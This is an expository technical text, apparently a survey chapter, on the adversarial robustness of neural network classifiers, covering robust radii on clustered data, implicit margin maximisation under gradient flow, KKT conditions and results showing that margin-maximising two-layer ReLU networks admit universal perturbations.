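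To fool F at the centre μ₁ of a positive cluster, the attacker moves the input a distance r, with a component of −r/√K along each positive centre and +r/√K along each negative one. The positive sum falls from 1 to 1 − rK₁/√K, and the negative sum rises from 0 to rK₂/√K. The score is their difference, 1 − r√K, which reaches zero at r = 1/√K. Min and Vidal showed that, with high probability, F withstands every attack slightly shorter than this critical radius, and the attack above succeeds when it is slightly longer.

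Spreading the change over several centres of the opposite class does not help an attacker against G if p is at least 2, because raising small contributions to the power p shrinks them. With p = 2, a change of 0.1 along a negative centre adds only 0.01 to that side. The attacker can do no better than move straight towards one centre of the opposite class. The score reaches zero halfway there, at a distance of √2/2 ≈ 0.71. The two centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can have a larger radius at both of them.

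Pointing each neuron at a single cluster does not by itself make the network robust. With p = 1, an attacker can bring the score to zero by moving the input a distance of 1/√(K₂ + 1), which weakens the one active neuron and activates all K₂ opposing neurons together. The table gives the radii at a cluster centre when half the clusters are positive.

| Classifier | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
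| Class averages | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Single clusters, p = 1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Single clusters, p ≥ 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When there are equally many positive and negative clusters, a network with p = 3 can make the same decisions as F, which uses a plain ReLU, because raising both terms of F to the power p does not change which one is larger. The same network can also represent the robust version of G, which does not use a plain ReLU. For K = 100, its training loss therefore has one global minimum with radius 0.10 and another with radius 0.71. Biases can also replace the power. Min and Vidal note that Frei and colleagues (2023) built a robust ReLU network for similar data with one carefully chosen bias per neuron. Min and Vidal conjecture that p affects which minimum training reaches.

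### Robustness along low-loss paths

Robust and non-robust minima need not lie in separate valleys of the training loss. In the 16-patch example, the filters

w_i = γ[(1 − s)v_i + s u_i]

lead in a straight line from γv at s = 0 to γu at s = 1. On clean inputs the correct class scores γ(15 + 25s) and the others score zero, so for large γ the loss stays close to zero the whole way. Under the worst attack the correct class keeps only γ(40s − 1.2), or zero if that is negative, while a wrong class gets 19.2γ. The classifier is therefore robust only for s above 0.51, and nothing in the training loss marks the point where this changes.

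In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined such paths between VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Like Garipov and colleagues, they found each path by training it on clean images, but they used a smooth curve instead of two straight segments. They then attacked nine evenly spaced networks along each path, within the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255.

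The clean loss again had no barrier, even when one or both networks at the ends of the path were adversarially trained. But the loss on attacked images peaked between the ends, most clearly when at least one end was adversarially trained. When both were, the networks along the path had similar clean loss to the ends but were less robust than either.

Along each path, the loss on attacked images closely tracked the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. The loss can therefore stay flat along a path through weight space while becoming more curved around each image.

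The adversarially trained networks had a higher clean training error than the ordinary ones, so they were near the minimum of the clean loss but not at it. Zhao and colleagues interpret the hill between ordinary and adversarially trained networks as geometric evidence that robustness involves a trade-off. That conclusion is hard to draw from these paths alone, because the search for them did not include attacks, so nothing in it favored robustness. When Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on attacked images instead, they found robust paths both between two adversarially trained networks and between two ordinary ones.

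Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) started from two adversarially trained networks, one trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255 and the other against l2 changes of length 1. A path between them trained on clean images had low accuracy under both attacks. They then trained the path on attacked images, choosing the more damaging of the two kinds of change at each step of the attack, and found networks along it that were robust to both. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to l-infinity and l1 attacks, also starting from two adversarially trained networks.

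These experiments suggest that robust networks can also form connected regions, but narrower ones than the region of low clean loss. A search guided only by clean loss can easily leave these narrower regions.

### When no robust minimum exists

For some training sets, no classifier is robust at every example. Two inputs with different labels cannot both have a radius larger than half the distance between them, and half that distance may be less than the attacker's budget. This is the only limit that a finite training set imposes. The nearest-neighbour rule gives every input the label of the closest training example. Its radius at each example is at least half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and a large enough network can approximate it.

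In image benchmarks, the classes are usually far enough apart to allow a robust classifier. Li and Li cite measurements by Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that typical attack budgets are often much smaller than the distance between classes. In Li and Li's own simulation, which has two classes with α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 1.2, the classes are too close together. Ignoring noise, examples from different classes differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, which is less than 2ε = 2.4, so an attacker can move any such pair to the same input. No classifier can label both examples correctly under every permitted attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 50%.

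Limits on robustness can be stricter for a whole distribution than for a finite sample. Min and Vidal cite proofs that some distributions have no robust classifier, and a result by Pal and colleagues (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small part of the input space.

A network can also have too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns n examples in d dimensions, with inputs scaled to about unit length and some random noise in the labels. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level allows for, so that it has partly memorised the noise. Under fairly general conditions on the data and the model, its output must then change, somewhere, at a rate of at least order

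√(nd/p)

Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded rate of change takes about nd.

The two networks for 10,000 perpendicular inputs are consistent with this formula when the inputs are rescaled to unit length. The linear classifier has 10,000 weights, for which the formula gives 100, and its rate of change is exactly 100. The network with one neuron per example has about 100 million parameters, for which the formula gives 1, and its rate of change around each training example is 2.

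For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which is more parameters than many image classifiers have. The comparison is rough because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d is smaller. The law also measures fit by squared error rather than cross-entropy, and a steep output somewhere in input space does not imply a small radius at the training examples. Li and Li add that results of this kind leave out the optimisation process. A shortage of parameters cannot fully explain fragile networks, since adversarial training makes the same architecture much more robust without adding parameters.

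## The limit of gradient flow: margin maximisation in weight space

When a training set has both robust and non-robust global minima, the classifier depends on which of them training approaches. For a linear classifier without a bias term, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. Lyu and Li proved the closest known counterpart for deep networks, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) strengthened it in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. This theorem concerns a margin in weight space, not a distance between inputs.

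### Conditions and conclusion

Write m_i(θ) = y_i f(x_i; θ) for the margin on example i. In a homogeneous network of degree L, doubling the weights multiplies every margin by 2^L, so a large margin may just mean large weights. The parameter margin removes this effect:

γ(θ) = min_i m_i(θ) / ‖θ‖^L

It is the smallest margin on the training set after the weights are rescaled to length one.

The theorem applies to gradient flow on a homogeneous network with a loss that falls off exponentially at large margins, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do. At some point in training, the loss must also be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The threshold for the summed loss is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss, so the threshold for the average loss over n examples is 1/n or (ln 2)/n. This is hard to meet on large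 datasets. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy has to fall below 0.000014. The network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 passes over the data was still at about twice that value.

From then on, the loss goes to zero, the length of the weights grows without bound, and their direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to that of a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

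A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions that an optimum must satisfy. The problem is equivalent to maximising the parameter margin. In a direction with parameter margin γ > 0, the shortest weights that meet the constraints have length γ^(−1/L), so the shortest weights overall lie in the direction with the largest parameter margin.

Lyu and Li proved that any point to which the direction θ/‖θ‖ keeps returning arbitrarily closely is a KKT direction. Their result does not guarantee that the direction converges, and they built a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for "definable" functions, a technical class that excludes functions that oscillate endlessly but includes the usual layers and losses, by showing that its path has finite length. Because the predictions of a homogeneous network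 depend only on the direction of its weights, the classifier also converges while the weights go to infinity.

The theorem makes no assumption about the network's width or initial weights, although both can affect which KKT point training reaches. Lyu and Li also proved a version for gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks that are smooth in their weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Other optimisers can behave differently. Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed in *Watch Your Step* that the limit of Adam, an adaptive method, depends on the step-size schedule.

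### Why the parameter margin grows

The proof is easiest to follow for the exponential loss. Let S = Σ exp(−m_i) be the loss summed over the training set. Gradient flow on S moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = Σ exp(−m_i) ∇m_i

As with linear classifiers, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the gradient. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as the second. Once the weights have grown enough to double both margins, the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55.

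The parameter margin itself can dip for short periods. Lyu and Li therefore tracked a smoothed version:

γ̃ = log(1/S) / ‖θ‖^L

S lies between exp(−m_min) and n·exp(−m_min), where m_min is the smallest margin. So log(1/S) is below m_min by at most log n, which is 10.8 for 50,000 examples. This gap divided by ‖θ‖^L goes to zero as the weights grow.

To see why γ̃ never decreases, split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Let ρ = ‖θ‖ be the length and u = θ/ρ the direction. For a function of degree L, Euler's theorem gives θ·∇m_i = L m_i, so

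ρ dρ/dt = θ·dθ/dt = L Σ exp(−m_i) m_i ≥ L S log(1/S)

The last step holds because every m_i is at least log(1/S). Once S is below 1, the right-hand side is positive and the weights keep getting longer. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is the sum of the two parts:

−dS/dt = (dρ/dt)² + ρ²‖du/dt‖²

Dividing by ρ dρ/dt and inserting the previous bound gives

d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L ‖du/dt‖² / (d(log ρ)/dt)

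The right-hand side is zero if the direction stands still and positive if it turns. Every turn therefore increases the smoothed margin.

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest parameter margin that any weights achieve, so its total increase is finite. Since log ρ goes to infinity, at some late times the direction must turn arbitrarily slowly relative to the growth of log ρ. The weights then move almost straight outwards, so θ is nearly a positive multiple of Σ exp(−m_i)∇m_i. This is the central KKT condition, up to a small error. Lyu and Li completed the argument by showing that the errors vanish in the limit. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate KKT points of this kind to describe networks after a finite training time.

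### The KKT conditions

The conditions involve one number λ_i, called a multiplier, for each training example.

| Condition | In words |
| --- | --- |
| y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i | The network classifies every training example correctly, with a margin of at least 1. |
| θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i; θ) | The weights are a combination of the gradients of the margins on the training examples. |
| λ_i ≥ 0 for every i | An example can only push the weights in the direction that increases its own margin. |
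| λ_i = 0 whenever y_i f(x_i; θ) > 1 | Only the examples with the smallest margin contribute. |

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. At a ReLU's kink, where the derivative is undefined, we may use any value between the slopes on the two sides.

The second condition, stationarity, says a good deal about a trained network. For one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ v_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0), it becomes

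w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i x_i

where the sum runs over the training examples on which neuron j is active. Each neuron's incoming weights are thus a weighted sum of training inputs. *ImpMIA* (2025) exploits stationarity to infer whether a given example was in a network's training set.

The KKT conditions can be checked by hand for the two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0). Its training points are x = 1, labelled +1, and x = −1, labelled −1. The weights (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) give both points a margin of exactly 1. Taking the slope at each kink as zero, the gradient of the margin is (1, 1, 0, 0) at the positive point and (0, 0, −1, 1) at the negative one. Multiplying each gradient by a multiplier of 1/2 and adding the results gives the weights, so this is a KKT point.

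The weights (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) also classify both points correctly, but the positive point has a margin of 2, so its multiplier must be zero. The negative point alone cannot produce the first two weights, so the KKT conditions fail. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) is the only KKT direction of this network. Gradient flow therefore approaches this direction whenever the average exponential loss falls below 0.5. In the limit, the decision boundary lies midway between the points, which is the most robust position.

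Lyu and Li derived another interpretation of the KKT conditions. If we treat the gradients of the network's output at the limit direction as fixed features of the inputs, the limit is the maximum-margin linear classifier for these features. It is a global optimum of the problem with fixed features, but a different direction would produce different features, which could allow a larger margin.

### KKT points that do not maximise the margin

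For linear classifiers the constraints are convex and every KKT point is a global optimum. In a network they are generally non-convex, and reaching a KKT point is comparable to reaching a point with zero gradient, which need not be a minimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed a case in which gradient flow converges to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. The network has two neurons and no biases:

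f(x) = v₁ max(w₁·x, 0) + v₂ max(w₂·x, 0)

Suppose the training set has two points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. At the start, the first neuron is active on both points, with v₁ > 0, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient, so its weights stay fixed while those of the first grow without bound. The second neuron's weights are therefore zero in the limit direction. Scaling that direction so that the network outputs 1 on both points gives w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2. The squared length of these weights is 8, so the parameter margin is 1/8 = 0.125.

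If each training point has its own neuron pointing straight at it, the squared length is only 3.88 and the parameter margin is 0.258, the maximum. Small changes can also improve the limit. Tilting the first neuron to w₁ = (0.01, 1.96) keeps the margin at the first point at 1 but lowers it to 0.96 at the second. A small second neuron can supply the missing 0.04, and the total squared length falls from 8 to 7.92.

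The difference also affects robustness. In the limit that gradient flow reaches, an input change of length 0.25 is enough to reduce the score at either point to zero, compared with 1.03 when there is one neuron per point.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro show that this outcome has a constant, positive probability under standard random initialisation. The constant is small here. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, the start described above occurs about 0.3% of the time, or 0.6% if the two neurons may swap roles. But the loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. With training points (1, a) and (−1, a), the single neuron needs a squared length of 2/a, which grows without limit as a shrinks, while two neurons never need more than 4.

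Fully connected linear networks of any depth always converge to a global optimum of the margin-maximisation problem. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the limit is at least a local optimum, but not necessarily a global one, if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. Convolutional networks, which share weights, can miss even a local optimum when this condition holds. Some of the counterexamples need initial weights that are exactly zero or exactly symmetric, which random initialisation almost never produces. The counterexamples therefore limit what the theorem can guarantee but do not show how often training misses an optimum.

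### Infinitely wide networks and vanishing weight decay

In the two-neuron example, training fails because no neuron is active on just one of the points. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, removed this obstacle by letting the number of neurons go to infinity. They proved that gradient flow then converges to a global maximum of the margin, under these assumptions:

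- Each neuron's output has degree 2 in the neuron's own weights, and for every possible neuron there is another with the opposite output.
- The output is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that does not change abruptly. Squared ReLU qualifies, but plain ReLU does not.
- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The initial neurons cover all directions.
- The distribution of weight over neuron directions converges, as do the relative contributions of the training examples to the gradient.

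The last assumption is the least satisfactory, because nobody had proved that it holds in this setting.

A global result is possible because an infinitely wide network can be described by how much squared weight lies in each direction, rather than by a list of its neurons. The network's score is linear in these amounts, so maximising the margin for a fixed total amount is a convex problem. The smallest total that represents a given function is its variation norm, and the limit has the largest margin among all functions with a variation norm of at most 1. If some direction could still improve the margin, neurons near it would grow faster than the rest. This requires some neurons to be near that direction, which is why the result needs its assumption about the initialisation. If all neurons start with identical weights, they stay identical, and the limit is usually not optimal.

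Chizat and Bach give no bound on how many neurons or how much time this takes. For plain ReLU they have only a partial result, which applies to a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set and relies on an assumption they call "arguably too strong". Their simulations with finite-width ReLU networks still fit the theory well.

*Regularization Matters* (2018) adds weight decay, a penalty λ‖θ‖², to the cross-entropy loss of a homogeneous network of any depth and width. As λ goes to zero, the parameter margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest possible value. This happens because a small penalty allows long weights, and when weights are long, even a modest advantage in parameter margin greatly reduces the loss. In the two-neuron example, weights of squared length 40 give scores of 5 in the worse direction and 10.3 in the better one, so the exponential loss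 on each point is 0.0067 and 0.000033 respectively. *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) establishes a related link between margin maximisation and the limit of optimisation problems whose minimum lies at infinity.

These results describe the global minimiser of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find because the penalised loss is still non-convex. Weight decay would not help in the two-neuron example, since the inactive neuron would still receive no gradient from the loss and the penalty would only shrink it. For networks, the global minimiser under vanishing weight decay can therefore differ from the limit of training without weight decay, whereas for linear classifiers the two have the same direction.

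### Several classes, biases and skip connections

With more than two classes, the margin on an example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Lyu and Li extended their theorem to this case. The constraints now require the correct logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1, so each pair of an example and a wrong class has its own multiplier. The threshold for the summed cross-entropy is again ln 2, because a loss below ln 2 on an example means its correct class has probability above one half.

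Homogeneity is a more serious restriction, because it fails in networks with biases in several layers or with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Ji and Telgarsky trained a standard DenseNet, which has both, and found that its parameter margins on CIFAR-10 images still converged. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) was an early extension of the theory to networks in which different groups of weights scale with different degrees.

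Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, went further. They require only that a network be close to a homogeneous one when its weights are large. Consider a single neuron with an output bias:

f(x) = v·max(w·x, 0) + c

In the network v·max(w·x, 0) + b, multiplying all weights by r multiplies the first term by r² but the bias by only r. Dividing by r² and letting r grow leaves v·max(w·x, 0), which Cai and colleagues call the homogenisation of the network. They proved that the parameter margin grows almost steadily, that the weights converge in direction, and that the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogenisation.

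The starting condition is stricter than before, requiring the average loss to fall below exp(−p(‖θ‖))/n, where p bounds the difference between the network and its homogenisation. The further a network is from being homogeneous, the lower its loss must be before the theorem applies. The closeness condition holds for VGG networks, for ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation, and for many smooth activations. However, the KKT conclusion also requires both the network and its homogenisation to be continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ordinary ReLU networks and networks with GELU, a smooth activation whose homogenisation is ReLU.

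Normalisation layers and softmax attention fall outside the theory altogether, because their outputs stay bounded however large their weights become. Standard transformers use both.

### Parameter margin and distance in input space

In a linear classifier without a bias, f(x) = θ·x, θ is both the weight vector and the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Dividing the score by ‖θ‖ therefore gives both the parameter margin and the l2 distance to the decision boundary, so maximising one maximises the other.

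In a network, the parameter margin depends on the total size of the weights, while the robust radius depends on how quickly the score changes around a particular input. Lyu and Li point out that the parameter margin still gives a lower bound on the robust radius. In a fully connected ReLU network with L layers and a full weight vector of length one, the score can change by at most L^(−L/2) per unit of distance. The robust radius is therefore at least L^(L/2) times the parameter margin, or twice the parameter margin for two layers. The bound is exact at the poor KKT point of the two-neuron example, where the parameter margin is 0.125 and the score reaches zero at a distance of 0.25. But the radius can be far larger than the bound, so a network with a smaller parameter margin can be the more robust one.

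Even when a network computes a linear function w·x, its architecture determines which distance the parameter margin measures. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro cite Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) for two examples. In a fully connected linear network, the shortest weight vector that meets the constraints also minimises the l2 norm of w, which maximises the l2 radius. In a two-layer diagonal network, where each input coordinate has its own chain of weights, the shortest weight vector minimises the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, which maximises the l-infinity radius.

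The classifier f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ behaves in the same way. Trained on the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), it tended to the direction (1, 0), which gives an l2 radius of 1, although 1.118 was possible. Its l-infinity radius is also 1, which is the maximum because the two points are only 2 apart in this norm.

With ReLU neurons, the parameter margin can favour a fragile network over a robust one. The previous section described two networks that fit the same labels on 10,000 perpendicular inputs of length 100. The robust network has a neuron for each example, and the fragile one is a linear classifier built from two neurons. Both give every training example a margin of 1, so their squared weight lengths are directly comparable.

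| Network | Squared length of the weights | Parameter margin | l2 robust radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron per example | 20,004 | 0.00005 | at least 50 |
| Linear classifier from two neurons | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The fragile network's parameter margin is 5,000 times as large as the robust network's. Almost all of the robust network's squared length comes from its 10,000 biases and 10,000 output weights. The biases make this network robust, but they affect the parameter margin only by adding length, which lowers it. The linear classifier has a smaller squared length because it uses the same two neurons for all examples, and this sharing also makes it fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir write that in networks, robustness and margin maximisation in parameter space "can even contradict each other".

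## Data on which every margin-maximising network is non-robust

Gradient flow may approach a KKT point that does not have the largest parameter margin, so comparing the margins of two networks does not show which one training approaches. Vardi and colleagues proved that on nearly perpendicular inputs every KKT point is non-robust, so gradient flow approaches a non-robust network whether or not its margin is the largest.

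### One shift for all training examples

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns m inputs of length √d in d dimensions. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and suppose that each class contains at least a share c of the examples. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

The network is again a two-layer ReLU network, with any number of neurons and with all weights and biases trained:

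f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0)

For every KKT point of the margin problem, one vector then fools the network at every training example:

z = η Σ_i y_i x_i, with η > 0

Subtracting z from any positive example lowers its score to −1 or less, and adding z to any negative example raises its score to 1 or more. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c.

For example, a dataset might have 3,000 perpendicular inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, half of them labelled positive. The formulas in the proof then give the perturbation z a length of 8.9, whereas the robust network, which has one neuron per example, withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. If the number of examples m and the dimension d grow in proportion, z stays about 8.9 long, while the length that the robust network withstands grows like √d.

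The proof starts from the stationarity condition, applied to both the weights and the biases:

w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i

b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij

Here λ_i is again the multiplier of example i, and s_ij is the slope of neuron j at x_i, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive.

Every training example must have a margin of exactly 1. If x_i had a larger margin, its multiplier would be zero and no neuron would contain a multiple of x_i. The score of x_i would then come only from its overlaps with other examples, which are at most p + 1 each, counting the bias. With so few examples, these overlaps could produce a margin above 1 only if some other example had a very large coefficient. That example's own margin would then exceed 1, so its multiplier would be zero, which contradicts its large coefficient.

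The contributions of the examples add up along u = Σ y_i x_i. Example i enters both w_j and u with the sign y_i, so the two signs cancel in the inner product:

w_j·u = v_j Σ_i λ_i s_ij (d + overlaps with the other examples)

The overlaps can subtract at most mp, which is less than d. So moving against u never raises the input of a neuron with a positive output weight and never lowers the input of a neuron with a negative one.

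The last step is to find how far the attacker must move. Some negative neurons may be inactive at x_i, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short first move brings them all to the threshold, after which the score falls steadily. The negative neurons must give at least cm negative examples a margin of 1, so their combined response to a move of ηu is at least roughly ηcm. Lowering the score from 1 to −1 therefore takes η ≈ 2/(cm). Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, u has length about √(md), and the whole move has length about 2√(d/m)/c.

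### Experiments with more examples than dimensions

The limit on m is severe for random inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, two random inputs of length √d typically have an inner product of about 32 in absolute value. Even if no pair exceeded this, the theorem would apply to at most 10 examples.

Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger training sets. They drew random inputs with random labels in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, and used between √d and d^1.5 examples (about 32 to 31,600 when d = 1,000). The networks had 1,000 neurons. To get close to a KKT point, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

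In every setting, a single shift in the direction of the theorem's z, much shorter than √d, changed the predicted labels of all examples on the margin. An example counted as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the smallest score, and at least 92% of examples met this criterion. The length of the shift hardly changed as the width varied from 100 to 8,000 neurons with m = d.

These results go beyond the theory by showing that the fragility is not confined to linearly separable data, since no linear classifier could be expected to fit 31,600 random labels in 1,000 dimensions. However, the known robust construction needs one neuron per example, so the experiments do not establish that a robust network of the same width exists for the largest training sets. In 100 dimensions such a network does exist, because the largest training set had only 1,000 examples, few enough for the construction.

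Vardi and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for training sets of any size, in which only the examples on the margin need to satisfy the conditions, since the others have zero multipliers. This version does not explain the experiments, where nearly all examples were on the margin. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit on m can be relaxed considerably.

### Clusters and new examples

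Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test examples and to training sets that can be much larger than the dimension. Their data form k equally likely clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_k have length √d, and an example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. Let p now be the largest absolute inner product between two centres, and let Δ = 4σ√d ln d. They assume

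k(p + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10

The training set consists of n ≥ k ln² d random examples. There is also an upper limit on n, but it grows faster than any power of d. The network is the same as before, with any width.

With high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, however many neurons the network has. Up to logarithmic factors, k training examples are also necessary, because no method can reliably label a cluster that is missing from its training data.

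The second theorem also assumes that each class contains at least a share c of the clusters. Then there is a vector z = η Σ y_j μ_j, with length at most a constant times √(d/k)/c, that changes the network's answer on almost all new examples when, as before, the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Yet a network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate and withstands changes of length √d/8 on almost all new examples.

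Both theorems follow from the same property of KKT points. Together, the positive neurons have a large component along every positive centre, and the negative neurons have one along every negative centre. This lets the network classify new examples from all clusters correctly, but it also lets an attacker combine small changes along all k centres.

A classifier can be both accurate and robust on this data. Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is small (σ = 1/√d), the nearest-neighbour rule also classifies new examples correctly, and the input must shift by order √d to change its answer.

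The assumptions are demanding, at least with the constants in the proof. For 100 perpendicular clusters, the condition requires at least about 44,000 dimensions when σ = 1/√d and more than 8 billion when σ = 1. The condition also implies that a linear classifier can label almost all of the data correctly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including when no linear classifier can separate the data.

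### Universal and transferable perturbations

In both settings, z depends only on the data, so one vector, up to its sign, fools the network on almost every input. Researchers had already observed such universal perturbations in practice. The same vector also fools every other two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could approach on this data, whatever its width or initial weights. This matches the observation that adversarial examples often transfer from one trained network to another. Neither theorem covers transfer between different kinds of architecture.

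### What happens to a robust start

Gradient flow may approach different KKT points from different starting weights, but under the conditions above all of them are non-robust. Even if gradient flow starts at a robust network, its limit is non-robust, because the robust network fits the data but is not a KKT point.

A look at its biases confirms this. Each neuron in the robust network is active on only one training example, x_j, and its output weight is y_j. The KKT conditions then require

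w_j = λ_j x_j and b_j = λ_j

The robust network's biases are negative, which is incompatible with nonnegative multipliers. Raising a neuron's bias increases the margin of the only example that activates it, so gradient flow raises the bias. This gradually removes the negative biases that kept the other neurons inactive.

Vardi and colleagues describe a network without this protection. It has one neuron per example and no biases, so a small shift can activate many opposing neurons at once, as in the single-cluster ReLU network discussed earlier. For d perpendicular inputs, half of them labelled positive, a shift of length 2√2 changes a score from 1 to −1, however large d is.

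Training can take extremely long to leave the robust network, though. For the 3,000 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the calculation is simple because each neuron responds only to its own example until the biases reach zero. Suppose training starts from the robust network with all weights and biases multiplied by α. Each neuron's bias starts at −α. The part of its input that comes from its weights starts at 2α and grows 10,000 times as fast as the bias. By the time the bias reaches zero, the margins are about a million times their initial size, and the radius has fallen to 2.6.

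The radius first rises from 50 to about 71, and drops below 50 again only when the margins are about 13 times their initial size. The convergence theorem requires an initial margin above ln 3,000 ≈ 8, so the average exponential loss is about 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower when the radius drops below 50. Even the experiments of Vardi and colleagues stopped at a loss of 10⁻³⁰. The limit is non-robust for every starting point that leads to it, but a network that starts out robust could remain so through any realistic amount of training.

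Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that two-layer ReLU networks trained from the usual small random weights become non-robust on perpendicular clusters after a finite number of steps.

### Where margin maximisation gives robustness

The theorems are weak when there are few clusters. The length of z is of order √(d/k), compared with √d for the robust network, so the ratio between them grows only like √k. With two or three clusters there may be no gap. Margin maximisation can also give the largest possible radius, as it does for linear classifiers without a bias and for the two-neuron network trained on x = −1 and x = 1.

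Both theorems also cover only two-layer ReLU networks. An experiment in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) suggests that more depth alone does not remove the problem. On data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, as did the two-layer ReLU network.

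A different activation can reverse the result. In the network that Min and Vidal proposed in 2024, each neuron outputs

v_j max(w_j·x, 0)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1)

From here on, p is this power. Dividing by ‖w_j‖^(p−1) keeps the network homogeneous of degree 2 for every p, so the theory of margin maximisation still applies. When p = 1, the network is an ordinary ReLU network without biases.

The table compares the class-average and single-cluster networks on a training set of 100 perpendicular centres of length one, half of them positive. For each network, it lists the smallest squared weight length that gives a margin of 1 on every example, and the robust radius.

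| Power p | Class averages: squared length | Class averages: radius | Single clusters: squared length | Single clusters: radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |

The parameter margin is therefore larger for class averages in the ordinary ReLU network and for single clusters when p = 3. For every p > 2, the single-cluster network has the largest possible parameter margin. The squared components of a neuron's direction along the centres add up to at most 1, so the p-th powers of those components add up to less than 1 unless the neuron points at one centre. Any other direction wastes some of the neuron's weight. Maximising the parameter margin when p > 2 therefore also gives the largest possible robust radius.

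This still does not guarantee that training produces a robust network. By symmetry, the network of class averages is also a KKT point for p = 3, so the result can again depend on the starting weights. Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow with p > 2 reaches a nearly optimal radius when the clusters are tight enough. Their proof uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy and covers a finite period of training. It also assumes very small initial weights, with at least one neuron clearly closest to each centre. Random initial weights in high dimensions do not meet this last condition, although networks in their experiments still became robust from random starts.

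More detailed labels can have a similar effect, even with ordinary ReLU neurons. Li and colleagues trained a network to identify each example's cluster, then summed the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class. Suppose the network has one neuron per cluster, with score max(w_j·x, 0), and each cluster centre μ_j has length one. No score can be negative, so a margin of 1 at μ_j requires the correct score to be at least 1. The shortest weight vector that achieves this is μ_j. The network with the largest parameter margin therefore points each neuron at its own cluster. As its weights grow, this network chooses the class of the nearest centre, which gives a radius of 0.71.

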